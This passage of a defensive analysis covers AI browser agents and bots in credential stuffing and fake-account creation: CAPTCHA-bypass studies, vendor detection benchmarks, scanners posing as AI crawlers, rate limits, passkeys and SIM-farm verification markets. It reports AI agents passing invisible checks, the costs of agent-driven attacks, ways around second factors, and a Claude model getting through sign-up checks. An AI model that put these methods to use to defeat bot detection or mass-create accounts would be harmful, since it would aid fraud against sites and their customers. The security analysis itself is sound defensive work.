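Ousat and colleagues also tested agent logins in sessions that reCAPTCHA v3 already trusted. They paired two agents with four language models and ran each of the eight combinations 100 times. The agents completed 710 of the 800 logins. Every completed login scored at least 0.9, and every failure occurred because the agent didn't submit the form. The choice of model affected how often the agents completed the login but not whether reCAPTCHA accepted them.

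The success rate ranged from 55% to 99%, depending on the combination. A login took between 56 and 206 seconds on average, and used between about 6,400 and 77,400 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The check did not measurably increase the time or computing needed, and logins were slow because the agent took a long time to fill in the two-field form.

At 56 seconds per login, one agent would need about 21 months and billions of tokens to try a million stolen passwords, so scripts remain cheaper for credential stuffing wherever they still work. The models tested were neither new nor especially fast, and better ones should take less time. Agents are better suited to creating fake accounts, because an attacker may need only hundreds, and each can be worth a few minutes of computing.

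### Comparing the defences' detection rates

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* ranks five products, including the company's own, Proof of Human. Roundtable sent bots to do five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form, writing a product review and completing a psychology experiment. A third of the bots were simple scripts, a third were tools that take control of a person's real browser, and the rest were AI agents. Each type of bot attempted each task ten times against each product, so every product faced 150 sessions.

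Proof of Human had the highest detection rate, about 87%. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, and Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, a device-identification product, came last. The lowest rate was 33%.

These rates combine all three kinds of bot, so they don't directly show how well each product detects AI agents, which is what someone choosing a defence against agents needs to know. A product could score 33% by catching every script and nothing else. Proof of Human, at the top of the table with 87%, missed about 20 sessions. Its detection rate for AI agents could be anywhere from 60%, if all 20 were agents, to 100%, if none were.

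hCaptcha's score needs a further caution. Roundtable counted a session as detected whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle, unless the agent went on to solve it. Many agents refused to try, and Roundtable had not specifically told them to. Those that did try mostly solved the puzzles easily. Roundtable therefore calls hCaptcha's result an upper bound, because part of it reflects the agents' good manners, which a determined attacker would try to get around.

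*Broken Gates*, by Ousat and colleagues, and Roundtable's test both found that invisible checks vary widely in strength, and they roughly agree on which are stronger. Turnstile let through several agents and nearly all the solving services in *Broken Gates*, and it ranked in the bottom two in Roundtable's test. reCAPTCHA v3 was the hardest for the services to pass and ranked in Roundtable's upper group. But it wasn't secure in either study, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent got past it on Roundtable's sign-up form.

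Roundtable and *Broken Gates* disagree on why some checks do better. Roundtable credits the three leading products' success to behavioural checks, because they examine how visitors type and move as well as what device they use, and agents click too precisely and type too evenly. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat and colleagues found that the same agent could pass reCAPTCHA v3 in one session and fail it in another without behaving differently. Both explanations could be partly right, since the products weigh their signals differently. But Roundtable sells behavioural detection, and its ranking of five products can't separate the effect of behavioural checks from the products' other differences. Ousat and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which makes their explanation of reCAPTCHA v3 more convincing.

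Both studies are small. An agent that fails all 20 attempts could still have a true pass rate of up to about 14%. Roundtable's 150 sessions give each overall rate a margin of error of roughly five to eight percentage points, and probably more because the sessions repeat the same five tasks. The large gaps in both studies are probably real, but differences of a few points between similarly ranked products might be due to chance.

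Neither study reports how often the checks reject real people. This is a serious omission, because a product that called every visitor a bot would detect 100% of bots. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more dramatic claim from another vendor, Resemble AI, that its own product flagged at least 98.8% of the same agents on which six competing tools got the scores in the title. Like Roundtable, Resemble ran the test in which its own product did best, and it gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for human visitors. Resemble's agents were disguised and Roundtable's ran with default settings, which may explain why the competitors did so much worse in Resemble's test.

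### hCaptcha's case for puzzles

hCaptcha (2026), a CAPTCHA vendor, argued in February that its puzzles remained "highly effective" against both bots and agents because it keeps changing them. When software starts to solve one type more often, the company withdraws or alters it. hCaptcha also expects people and AI models to keep perceiving images slightly differently, even after the models match people on standard tests. If so, designers can keep finding tasks that people finish in a few seconds but software fails.

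The argument has some independent support. Only two of the seven services in *Broken Gates* sold hCaptcha solutions, and they were slower than the fastest services on other puzzles. No agent solved the hardest examples. A benchmark with a fixed set of puzzles also can't test a defence that changes its puzzles in response to attacks, so HLL's results don't refute hCaptcha's claim.

hCaptcha's main evidence is weaker. The company says total attack volume regularly falls by 70% to 90% after a site adopts its enterprise product, even if the site already had a web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests. It doesn't say how many sites it looked at, how it chose them or how it identified attacks. The enterprise product also includes invisible detection, so the drop can't be attributed to the puzzles alone. Sites often buy protection during an attack, and some of those attacks would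 have died down anyway.

Even if the figure is right, a site that had faced a million malicious login attempts would still face between 100,000 and 300,000. That reduction could be worthwhile, since hCaptcha's stated aim is to make attacks slower and more expensive. It says this is particularly useful when an attacker spreads requests over millions of household IP addresses, each sending only one or a few a day. A puzzle makes every request more expensive, including those that a per-address rate limit would miss.

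hCaptcha wrote this before the newest models appeared, and at the time it described real people's use of browser agents as minimal. It was already critical of some of the companies that make them. hCaptcha accused certain agent makers of avoiding detection in the same ways as criminals do, and said it had found fraud campaigns that were "likely using" Comet. That sits awkwardly with Comet's refusals in *Broken Gates*. The refusals covered one kind of task in one set of tests, though, and hCaptcha published no evidence for its suspicion, so the two accounts don't settle how safe Comet is.

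### How many sites have a working defence

*State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), from DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, describes a test of ten kinds of bot on popular websites. Of the sites tested, 65.3% stopped none of the bots and 2.4% stopped all ten. 5.5% stopped every basic bot, and 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser.

In June 2026, DataDome sent its bots to the home pages of 21,491 sites (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*), and the results sound worse than they are. A home page is normally open to anyone, so a site has little reason to challenge a visitor who merely loads it. Many sites put their checks on the login or sign-up page instead, which the scan in *Broken Gates* also had to allow for. A site could therefore fail all ten of DataDome's tests and still protect its accounts well. The results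 are more relevant to scraping, where the home page is itself a target, than to credential stuffing or fake accounts.

The trend is also uncertain. In 2024, 8.4% of the sites DataDome tested stopped every bot. Only 2.8% did so a year later, and the 2026 figure was slightly lower still, at 2.4%. The share that stopped none rose by about four percentage points in 2026, from 61.2% the year before (DataDome, 2025). Sites may have done worse in 2026 because DataDome made the test harder by adding imitation AI agents and other advanced bots.

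DataDome's customer traffic records are some of the best available evidence that AI software is reaching login pages. Monthly requests to those pages from AI bots rose from 11.9 million in January 2026 to 99.7 million in June. The June figure averages about 1,300 requests per site across more than 75,000 customer sites, or roughly 44 a day. DataDome acknowledges that some of these requests may come from legitimate agents acting for users. For example, an assistant checking an order can at first look just like a bot trying to get into someone's account (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*).

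Most abuse doesn't seem to need an AI agent. Simple bots that make no effort to hide accounted for 49% of the malicious bot traffic that DataDome sampled, while AI agents and crawlers together made up 1.25% of all requests to its customers. These figures are consistent with attackers using the cheapest tool that works. Some attackers also avoid the browser. Pogorelec notes that requests sent directly to an app's or site's underlying services may never run the code that a browser check depends on, so even a perfect invisible check on the login page would miss them.

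### What the academic study advises

Ousat and colleagues advise sites to treat a solved puzzle as weak evidence that the visitor is a person. A site should verify each token on its own server and tie it to the request, so nobody can use it twice. It can also look for signs of solving services in its traffic and exploit gaps in what those services offer. These measures make abuse less convenient, but a fresh token from a paid worker would still be valid.

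The study's other recommendation is to tie trust to something an attacker can't move from one place to another. An invisible check has to trust signals that ordinary people already have, or it would turn away too many customers. Attackers can obtain many of those signals, and once they have, the check adds no measurable cost to each further attempt. Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this, because the agents tested already scored as well as genuine users.

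Ousat and colleagues suggest device attestation, a cryptographic statement from the hardware or its maker that a request comes from a genuine device. They also suggest checks that distinguish normal use of an account from automated use. An attacker could still buy devices, but if each device can attest only to its own requests, a site can count attempts per device, and spreading an attack over a million network addresses no longer hides its size.

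## Credential stuffing: a marketplace attacked under an AI agent's name

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times during one week in October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots, provided the figures and found that the visits came from a conventional credential stuffing operation whose attackers had taken the agent's name. Nothing in the published account suggests that an AI agent made any of the attempts.

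Impersonating an AI agent takes almost no skill. Every browser or crawler sends a line of text describing itself, called the user-agent string, with each request, and whoever controls the software can write anything there. The false name helps an attacker because a site that wants business from AI shoppers may exempt well-known agents from some of its checks. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* (2026) warns that a false name "can turn an allowlist into an attack surface". An impostor can also blend in with plenty of real traffic, since DataDome counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026.

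The disguise was otherwise poor. Cequence also examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October, and 85% of them only read pages or compared products. About one in seven, or roughly 40,000, went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. The supposed shopping agent visited the sign-in page 414,210 times and never looked at a product, so it was easy to recognise from its behaviour. It made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across the five industries that week, so anyone who sorted traffic by name would have concluded that AI agents mostly attack login pages.

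It is odd that all 414,210 attempts failed. Shuman Ghosemajumder, who used to run Google's work against click fraud, estimated in 2017 that up to 2% of credential stuffing attempts succeed. Even a 0.1% success rate would have given the attackers access to about 400 accounts. The marketplace may have rejected the requests before it checked any passwords, or the attackers' list may have been worthless. Either way, the case is poor evidence of how well the marketplace's customers chose their passwords.

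### A genuine agent that looked like a browser

Cequence's second case is nearly the reverse, with an agent that presented itself throughout as an ordinary desktop browser. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a major telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether phones qualified for trade-in and put devices in carts. Pogorelec names neither the carrier nor the agent.

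A routine browser update revealed that the suspicious traffic was automated. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, because each person's computer updates at its own pace. The suspicious traffic went from almost none to about 98% on the new version in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a fleet of browsers in a data centre. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue while monitoring it.

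The agent was apparently working for real customers, who could read out a code or approve a prompt on their own phones, so its success with multi-factor authentication doesn't mean that it bypassed the second factor.

The two cases show that an agent's name is close to useless as evidence. A site that admitted traffic under the famous name and blocked unnamed automation would have let in the marketplace's attackers and, if it had detected the telecom agent, turned away paying customers. Most genuine agents seem to resemble the telecom one. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security vendor Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026.

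Agents on login pages are no longer rare either. More than 65% of Arkose's customers saw them on logins, registrations, checkouts or similar transactions in those three months. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter and saw Meta's personal agent, Muse, reach sensitive forms. The Datatech Times' *Cequence finds Meta's Muse AI agent bypassing security at scale* (2026) adds that within two weeks Muse appeared at more than half the customers Cequence studied. All three vendors sell ways to manage such traffic, and Cequence published its finding alongside a new product that does so, so their exact percentages deserve some caution. But the three agree that agents that sign in for their owners became common in the second half of 2026.

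### Scanners that posed as AI crawlers

Two months earlier, attackers had used the same disguise to search websites for passwords, cloud access keys and private keys in files that site owners sometimes leave exposed by mistake. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026) reports that their scanners used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners were looking for secrets rather than testing known ones, so this wasn't credential stuffing, but a key found this way could open a database of customer logins.

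Traffic under six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, came from the same 824 network addresses between 28 July and 23 August. Markovic (2026), in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*, notes that the traffic volumes for these names were within 0.2% of each other. Independent companies' crawlers would be unlikely to visit in such equal numbers, so a single program was probably rotating through a list of names. The same software had used more than 1,500 other names in the previous 90 days, mostly those of ordinary browsers.

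One of the forged names, Google-Extended, was a mistake. Site owners put it in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training, but no Google crawler uses it as a name, so all 263,849 sessions that carried it were fake. The forged ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's exactly, so no rule based on the name could have separated the forged sessions from real ones.

AI companies publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 addresses was on them. The six impostors also never requested robots.txt, whereas Anthropic's real crawler requested it more than any other file, in 12% of its requests. GreyNoise advises sites that give a crawler special treatment because of its name to check its address too. It has no evidence that the scanners obtained any files.

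A similar campaign followed in October. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that posed as 32 AI bots, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributes the scanner to one actor who hunted for credentials at 48% of the affected organisations, but that share is hard to interpret without the number affected. Fastly, another company that delivers and protects web traffic, counts more than six million requests of this kind in *AI Bot Cosplay*. The disguise is evidently popular, but copying a name takes so little effort that its popularity doesn't show whether it works.

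Address lists work for crawlers, which run on the company's own servers, but not for browser agents on customers' laptops, because no company can publish the home IP addresses of all those customers. Cryptographic signatures can expose impostors in both cases, if the genuine agents sign their requests.

### What rate limits cover

A rate limit works the same way whatever name a visitor gives, but attackers who use credential stuffing keep their login attempts below the usual limits per IP address and per account.

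A cap per address limits the attacker to a simple product:

attempts per hour = number of addresses × cap per address

If a site allows ten login attempts per IP address per hour, someone with one address and a million stolen username-password pairs would need 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to try them all. With 10,000 addresses, it would take ten hours. The site could lower the cap, but customers at the same office or university, or on the same mobile network, often share an address, and a very low cap would lock them all out.

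The August scanners show how thinly real attackers spread their traffic. Their 824 addresses were in 795 separate networks, so blocking a whole network would usually have removed only one address. If each of the six matched names was used in as many sessions as Google-Extended, the total was about 1.6 million, or an average of roughly three sessions an hour from each address, and few sites would set a cap that low.

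Per-account lockouts fail for another reason. They were designed to stop password guessing, in which an attacker tries many passwords on one account. Someone with a stolen list usually has one password for each account, tries it once and moves on. The US standards agency NIST, in the 2025 revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, tells sites to allow no more than 100 consecutive failures on an account. That limit is sensible against guessing, but credential stuffing never comes near it. Locking accounts after a single failure would catch the attack, but it would also lock out everyone who mistypes a password and let anybody with a list of usernames lock out the site's customers at will.

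A count of failures across the whole site covers what both of these miss. The table shows an invented attack in which someone tries a million pairs in one day, one per account, from 50,000 addresses. All its figures are illustrative.

| What the site counts | Ordinary day | Day of the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per address | 1 or 2 | 20, less than one an hour | Stays under a cap of ten an hour |
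| Failures per account | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | Stays under a lockout at five failures |
| Failures across the site | 5,000 | About 1,000,000 | Rises to about 200 times the usual number |

An attacker can lower the last figure only by making fewer attempts or spreading them over a longer time. Using more addresses or accounts doesn't reduce it. Spread evenly over a year, the same list would produce about 2,740 attempts a day, which would still raise this site's normal daily failures by more than half. A much larger site with 100,000 failures on an ordinary day would see a rise of less than 3% and might overlook it.

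A site-wide count of failed logins can reveal an attack, but it doesn't identify which attempts to block. During the attack, the site can ask anyone using an unfamiliar device for more proof of identity. This inconveniences some honest customers for a few hours, but closing the login page would keep everyone from logging in. The site can also group the failures by a shared trait, such as browser version or claimed name. At the marketplace, this breakdown would have immediately shown a 100% failure rate under one agent's name.

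Pogorelec gives a larger example of what per-visitor checks can miss. At a global consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days, or about 113,000 a day. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence sells behavioural analysis, and the figures don't show how many of the blocked attempts came from real customers. An attack of that size would still be hard to miss in a site-wide count, even if each attempt looked ordinary.

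Credential stuffing predates AI agents. Akamai (2018) detected more than 8.3 billion malicious login attempts in May and June 2018, or nearly 1,600 every second. Attackers made these attempts with scripts, years before a language model could operate a browser.

### What one agent login costs

The marketplace attack averaged about 41 attempts a minute, which one script can easily manage. At 56 seconds per login, the fastest agent speed in *Broken Gates*, an attacker would have needed about 39 agents running continuously to match that rate.

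The computing bill would probably deter an attacker more. At the 6,400 to 77,400 tokens per login measured in that study, 414,210 logins would have used between 2.7 billion and 32 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the week of unsuccessful attempts would have cost between $2,700 and $32,000.

Failed attempts are what make agents so expensive here, because the attacker pays for them as well:

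cost per working account = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If one pair in 200 works, again an illustrative figure, an attacker needs an average of 200 attempts to find each working account. At the same token price, those attempts cost between $1.28 and about $15.50. Cheaper models would reduce that cost, but a script would still use no tokens.

Raising attackers' costs slightly can matter because they have many other sites to choose from. Okta's *The State of Secure Identity Report* says credential stuffing attempts and bot traffic fell by 90% at some larger organisations using its bot detection. Okta sells that product, and the attackers may have moved to less protected sites. That would still benefit the organisations paying for the defence, but not the sites attacked instead.

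Some AI agents avoid the browser as well. Cequence (2026) described a case in June in which agents sent requests directly to a company's systems, often from household addresses and with valid credentials, so browser-based checks had nothing to examine. Cequence concluded that "AI agents do not run browsers", but its own telecom case contradicted this a few months later. Still, an AI system that already has a valid login may not need to see the page, in which case it avoids the overhead of running a browser and the checks that look for one.

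AI can also make credential stuffing cheaper without making the login attempts itself. Once a model has helped to write or repair a script, the script can make each attempt for almost nothing. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, a November 2026 article from the news site CyberScoop, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged AI-assisted attacks in general to be faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

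The assessment "not novel" is less reassuring for credential stuffing than for most attacks, because the technique has always depended on volume and a fall in its cost leads fairly directly to more of it. But the assessment also means that a site doesn't need a new kind of defence for each new AI model, and that the marketplace's attackers were typical in relying on an old method.

### Where agents matter more

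Testing passwords and using the accounts are separate stages, and different people may carry them out. According to Akamai's guide to credential stuffing, attackers who find working username and password pairs may use them or sell them to other criminals. At the illustrative success rate of one in 200, a list of a million pairs yields 5,000 accounts. The logins for these accounts are known to work, so no money spent on them is wasted on failed pairs.

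The work also becomes less uniform after login. Nearly every login form takes the same two inputs, but the accounts vary from site to site and from customer to customer. One may hold loyalty points, another a saved card, another only old receipts. An agent can work out what an unfamiliar account page contains without a script for that site. The tokens, some tens of thousands over a few minutes, would cost little compared with the value of a good account. It is therefore more plausible that criminals would use agents after login than at the login form, although none of the published Cequence cases shows them doing so.

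Attempts to compromise accounts after login more than quadrupled, to an average of 402,000 per organisation, according to the *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) from HUMAN Security, another bot-detection vendor. HUMAN doesn't attribute the rise to AI agents.

A successful login can expose data about many people besides the account holder. In 2023, attackers used passwords stolen in breaches of other sites to open customers' accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Customers could see details of their genetic relatives, so the attackers obtained profile data on about 6.9 million people, far more than the number whose passwords they had. They did this without browser agents. Monitoring only the login page would have been unlikely to detect the collection of relatives' data.

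Agents can also help attackers collect credentials in the first place. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used a group of AI agents to gather thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator's help. A model's flexibility is worth paying for in tasks such as searching unfamiliar systems and recovering from errors.

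Cequence recommends that, after login, sites reserve tighter rate limits and requests for extra proof, known as step-up checks, for risky actions. These include payments, new payees and changes to the control of an account, such as a new recovery address. The telecom agent could then keep reading bills without interruption, and its owner would confirm a purchase. The same proof stops a thief whether the visitor is a person, a script or an agent, so the site doesn't have to tell them apart. Step-up checks do little for privacy, however, because attackers can still read account data, which was all the 23andMe attackers had to do.

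### Breached-password checks, second factors and passkeys

The defences described so far limit how many stolen passwords an attacker can try, or what the attacker can do with one that works. Other defences make a stolen password useless, and they work equally well against scripts and agents.

A breached-password check compares a customer's password with a collection of leaked ones. NIST's guidelines require sites to do this whenever someone sets or changes a password, and to refuse any password in the collection. The site must not reveal the password to whoever keeps the collection, and in 2018 the British computer scientist Junade Ali published a way to avoid that. The site turns the password into a hash, a scrambled string of fixed length that can't easily be reversed, and sends only the first five characters of the hash to the service that holds the collection. The service returns every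 leaked hash that starts with those five characters, and the site looks for a full match on its own computers. Many passwords share each of the roughly one million possible five-character openings, so the service can't tell which password the customer uses.

The check catches passwords already in circulation, which are the ones credential stuffing relies on most. It misses recently stolen passwords that criminals haven't yet shared. A password that was safe when the customer chose it may also leak later through another site, so a check made only at sign-up goes out of date. Sites can repeat the check at each login, when the customer types the password anyway, and ask for a new one if it has since appeared in a leak.

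A second factor also protects accounts whose stolen passwords are not yet on any list. OWASP's guidance on credential stuffing calls multi-factor authentication by far the best defence against most password attacks. Harrell (2026), a marketing director at Cequence, concludes from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, that enforcing a second factor is "non-negotiable" for applications exposed to the internet. Harrell adds that the report has recommended the same basic care with credentials for years. Cequence sells login protection and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but OWASP, which sells none, gives much the same advice.

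Enforcement matters because the second factor is optional on many sites and does nothing for customers who never turn it on. If, hypothetically, 30% of customers use one, an attacker with 5,000 working username and password pairs can still open about 3,500 accounts. If a site asks for the code only after a correct password, the attacker also learns that the password is right and can try it on other sites.

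Attackers can get around some second factors too. F5's *2023 Identity Threat Report* (2023) found that bypasses had become more common, through malware, phishing and other deception. In a typical phishing attack, the victim types a code into a fake login page and the attacker passes it to the real site before it expires. This takes effort for each victim, so it doesn't suit testing a million username and password pairs. It could still be worthwhile for selected accounts, and an attacker might use AI to deceive many people at once.

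Passkeys remove the reusable secret. When a customer creates one, their phone or computer generates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who steals data from this exchange can't use it to log in elsewhere, because each login uses a new challenge and each site has its own pair of keys.

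The device also ties each passkey to the genuine site's address, so it won't sign in to a lookalike page even if the page fools the customer. Passkeys belong to the FIDO2 family of standards, which F5 found significantly more resistant to the bypasses it had observed. In its guidelines, NIST now tells sites to offer at least one phishing-resistant option wherever they require two factors, and a code that the customer types in doesn't qualify.

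A passkey protects only the login. An attacker who uses malware to steal an open session can act as the customer without logging in, and a fraudster can create a passkey for a fake account as easily as anyone else. Many sites also keep the password as a fallback for customers who lose their devices, so someone with a stolen password can still log in without the passkey.

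## Fake accounts: the SIM-card network closed by Europol in 2025

Passkeys and second factors protect existing accounts, but one of the main obstacles to creating fake ones is phone verification. Many sites text a code to each new user and won't open the account without it. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a business that rented out phone numbers to get past this check. Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported the operation, codenamed SIMCARTEL. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* reports Europol's estimate that customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

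### What the network rented out

The business kept its SIM cards in SIM boxes, devices that hold many cards and connect them to mobile networks. A customer entered a rented number in a website's sign-up form, the website texted a verification code to the SIM box, and the business passed the code on to the customer. This looked the same to the website as a code typed by someone holding the phone. The numbers came from more than 80 countries and worked on more than 160 online services, according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*.

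According to Europol, police seized equipment including 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers (Paganini, 2025, *SIMCARTEL operation*). They also took over the network's two websites and arrested seven people, including five Latvian nationals suspected of running or supporting the service.

The 40,000 cards were only the active ones. If each number had opened one account on each of 160 services, the total would have been 6.4 million accounts, far short of 49 million. The network must therefore have replaced its cards several times, or some services must have let one number verify many accounts. A site can guard against the second possibility by limiting how many accounts it will open per number.

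Europol linked the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases. Victims in Austria lost at least €4.5 million, and the State Police of Latvia put losses there at about €420,000. Across 49 million accounts, that is about one known case per 15,000 and about ten cents in known losses per account. Customers are unlikely to have paid for so many accounts to earn so little, so either most of the fraud is uncounted or they wanted most of the accounts for something else, such as spam or fake followers.

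Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes how the frauds worked. Some fraudsters posed as buyers of second-hand goods and sent the sellers to phishing pages. Others messaged parents on WhatsApp, pretending to be a son or daughter who had a new number and urgently needed money. Operators of fake shops listed rented numbers as their contact details, so a number could be useful long after sign-up. Neither Eurojust nor the Latvian police mention AI. The network sold its tools to other criminals as a service, and a customer could have used the numbers just as easily with a script, a browser agent or people typing by hand.

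### What a sign-up asks for

A sign-up can have up to five steps, though few sites use all of them. A browser agent helps with any step that only involves reading a page and acting on it, but it doesn't help an abuser obtain something that exists outside the browser.

| Step | What a browser agent can do | What the abuser still has to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fill in an unfamiliar form without a script written for that site | Plausible names and details, which a language model can invent |
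| CAPTCHA | Solve many puzzles, though slowly | A browser session that an invisible check will trust |
| Email address | Open the inbox and follow the confirmation link | An address, often free |
| Phone number | Type in the code | A number that can receive the code |
| Identity document | Upload a file | A document that passes the check, or an account that someone else has verified |

The Claude model that opened a PyPI account was held up by the email and phone steps as well as by the CAPTCHA.

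Email is the weaker of the two contact checks, because anyone can get disposable addresses in bulk. Okta, working with the University of Cyprus, investigated sign-up campaigns in late 2025 that relied on such addresses and traced the campaigns to a criminal ecosystem based in Vietnam. The campaigns were used for SMS pumping, in which a fraudster makes a site send many texts to phone numbers that earn the fraudster a share of the delivery fees. The site pays for every text, and the fraudster profits even if nobody uses the account. A site that adds a phone check to keep out fake accounts therefore also needs to limit how many codes it sends.

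Identity checks are the most demanding step, but abusers can buy their way past them too. *SecuritySnack*, from the domain-tracking company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop selling TikTok accounts that had apparently already passed China's real-name registration. Another shop sold Google advertising accounts with established trust for about £5 to €300. Buyers skip the sign-up, so tests of how the form was filled in won't catch them. The site has to look for later signs that the account has changed hands, such as a new device or a sudden change in activity.

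### The price of a phone check

In December 2025, the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of using a phone number to receive one text-message code and get past a platform's phone check. The university described the project in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), appeared in *Science* and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and calculate the index from four of them at any one time.

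The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 10,000 and ignores failures and bulk discounts.

| Country of the number | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

Even at these prices, an American phone number costs about 50 times as much as having a CAPTCHA solved. The solving services that Ousat and colleagues tested charged at most half a cent per CAPTCHA, so an agent that solved them for free would lower the combined cost of the number and the CAPTCHA only from 26.5 cents to 26 cents.

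Agents also cost money to run. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the two-field logins that Ousat and colleagues tested would cost between 0.6 and 7.7 cents each, and most sign-up forms are longer. For someone who wants 100,000 accounts on one site, replacing a working script with an agent would probably make each account more expensive. An agent makes more sense for creating a few accounts on each of many sites, where writing and repairing the scripts would take most of the effort.

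As with stolen passwords, an abuser pays for failed attempts too. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with numbers from two large providers. One provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and the other's more than 90%. An abuser therefore needs nearly five attempts per account with the first provider and just over one with the second, so the first is the better deal only if it charges less than about a quarter as much. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, adds that some platforms ban an IP address after a failed registration, which makes failures even more expensive.

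Much of the difference between the two providers came from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which businesses buy by the thousand from communications companies, are cheap, but they often carry data showing where they came from, and many platforms now reject them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to distinguish from a genuine customer's. Rejecting virtual numbers forces abusers to buy the more expensive kind, but also turns away some honest people who use virtual numbers for privacy.

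### What the price differences imply for defence

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification to buy them. They argue that other countries could discourage online manipulation by regulating SIM cards. Comparing countries can't establish the cause on its own, because Japan and Britain differ in many other ways. Russia provides somewhat better evidence. After it banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers, starting in September 2025, though those operating from Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries.

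The main weakness of national SIM rules is that when a platform accepts numbers from any country, an abuser can buy them wherever they are cheapest. Strict rules in Japan do little to protect Japanese users of Facebook or Instagram, because a fake account registered with a British number can post to them as easily as one registered with a Japanese number.

Messaging apps are different because they show users' phone numbers. A fraudster who poses on WhatsApp as someone's daughter in Vienna will be more convincing with an Austrian number. This explanation fits the large price gap in the index, where a verification cost $1.02 on average for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but about ten cents for Instagram and X. Meta owns both WhatsApp and Instagram, so the gap doesn't simply reflect how much a company spends on security.

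Prices before elections fit the same pattern. The researchers examined prices for accounts on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found average increases of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. They found no link to elections for Facebook or Instagram, where influence campaigns don't need local numbers. They think influence operations raised prices by increasing demand, although the buyers can't be identified from prices alone. An extra 15 cents per account is unlikely to stop a political campaign, but a sudden rise could alert a platform that someone is buying accounts in bulk.

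A platform could gain some of messaging apps' advantage by showing each account's country of origin, as X now does. The researchers recommend this but point out that many vendors already offer ways around it.

Other measures reduce the supply of numbers. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, collections of SIM cards that supply this market. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, reports that the British operator VodafoneThree has since shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency in a trial that helped locate and disrupt several of them. Operators are well placed to help because they can see where a card connects to the network and how its owner uses it, while a website can check only that someone typed in the right code.

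SIM farms also route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from. Closing one therefore removes a supply of trusted-looking IP addresses as well as phone numbers, which makes a site's IP and phone checks more reliable. It is uncertain how long this benefit lasts. The *Science* study's data end less than three months before the SIMCARTEL raid, so they can't show whether the raid raised prices. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a new supplier can recover the cost of its cards quickly.

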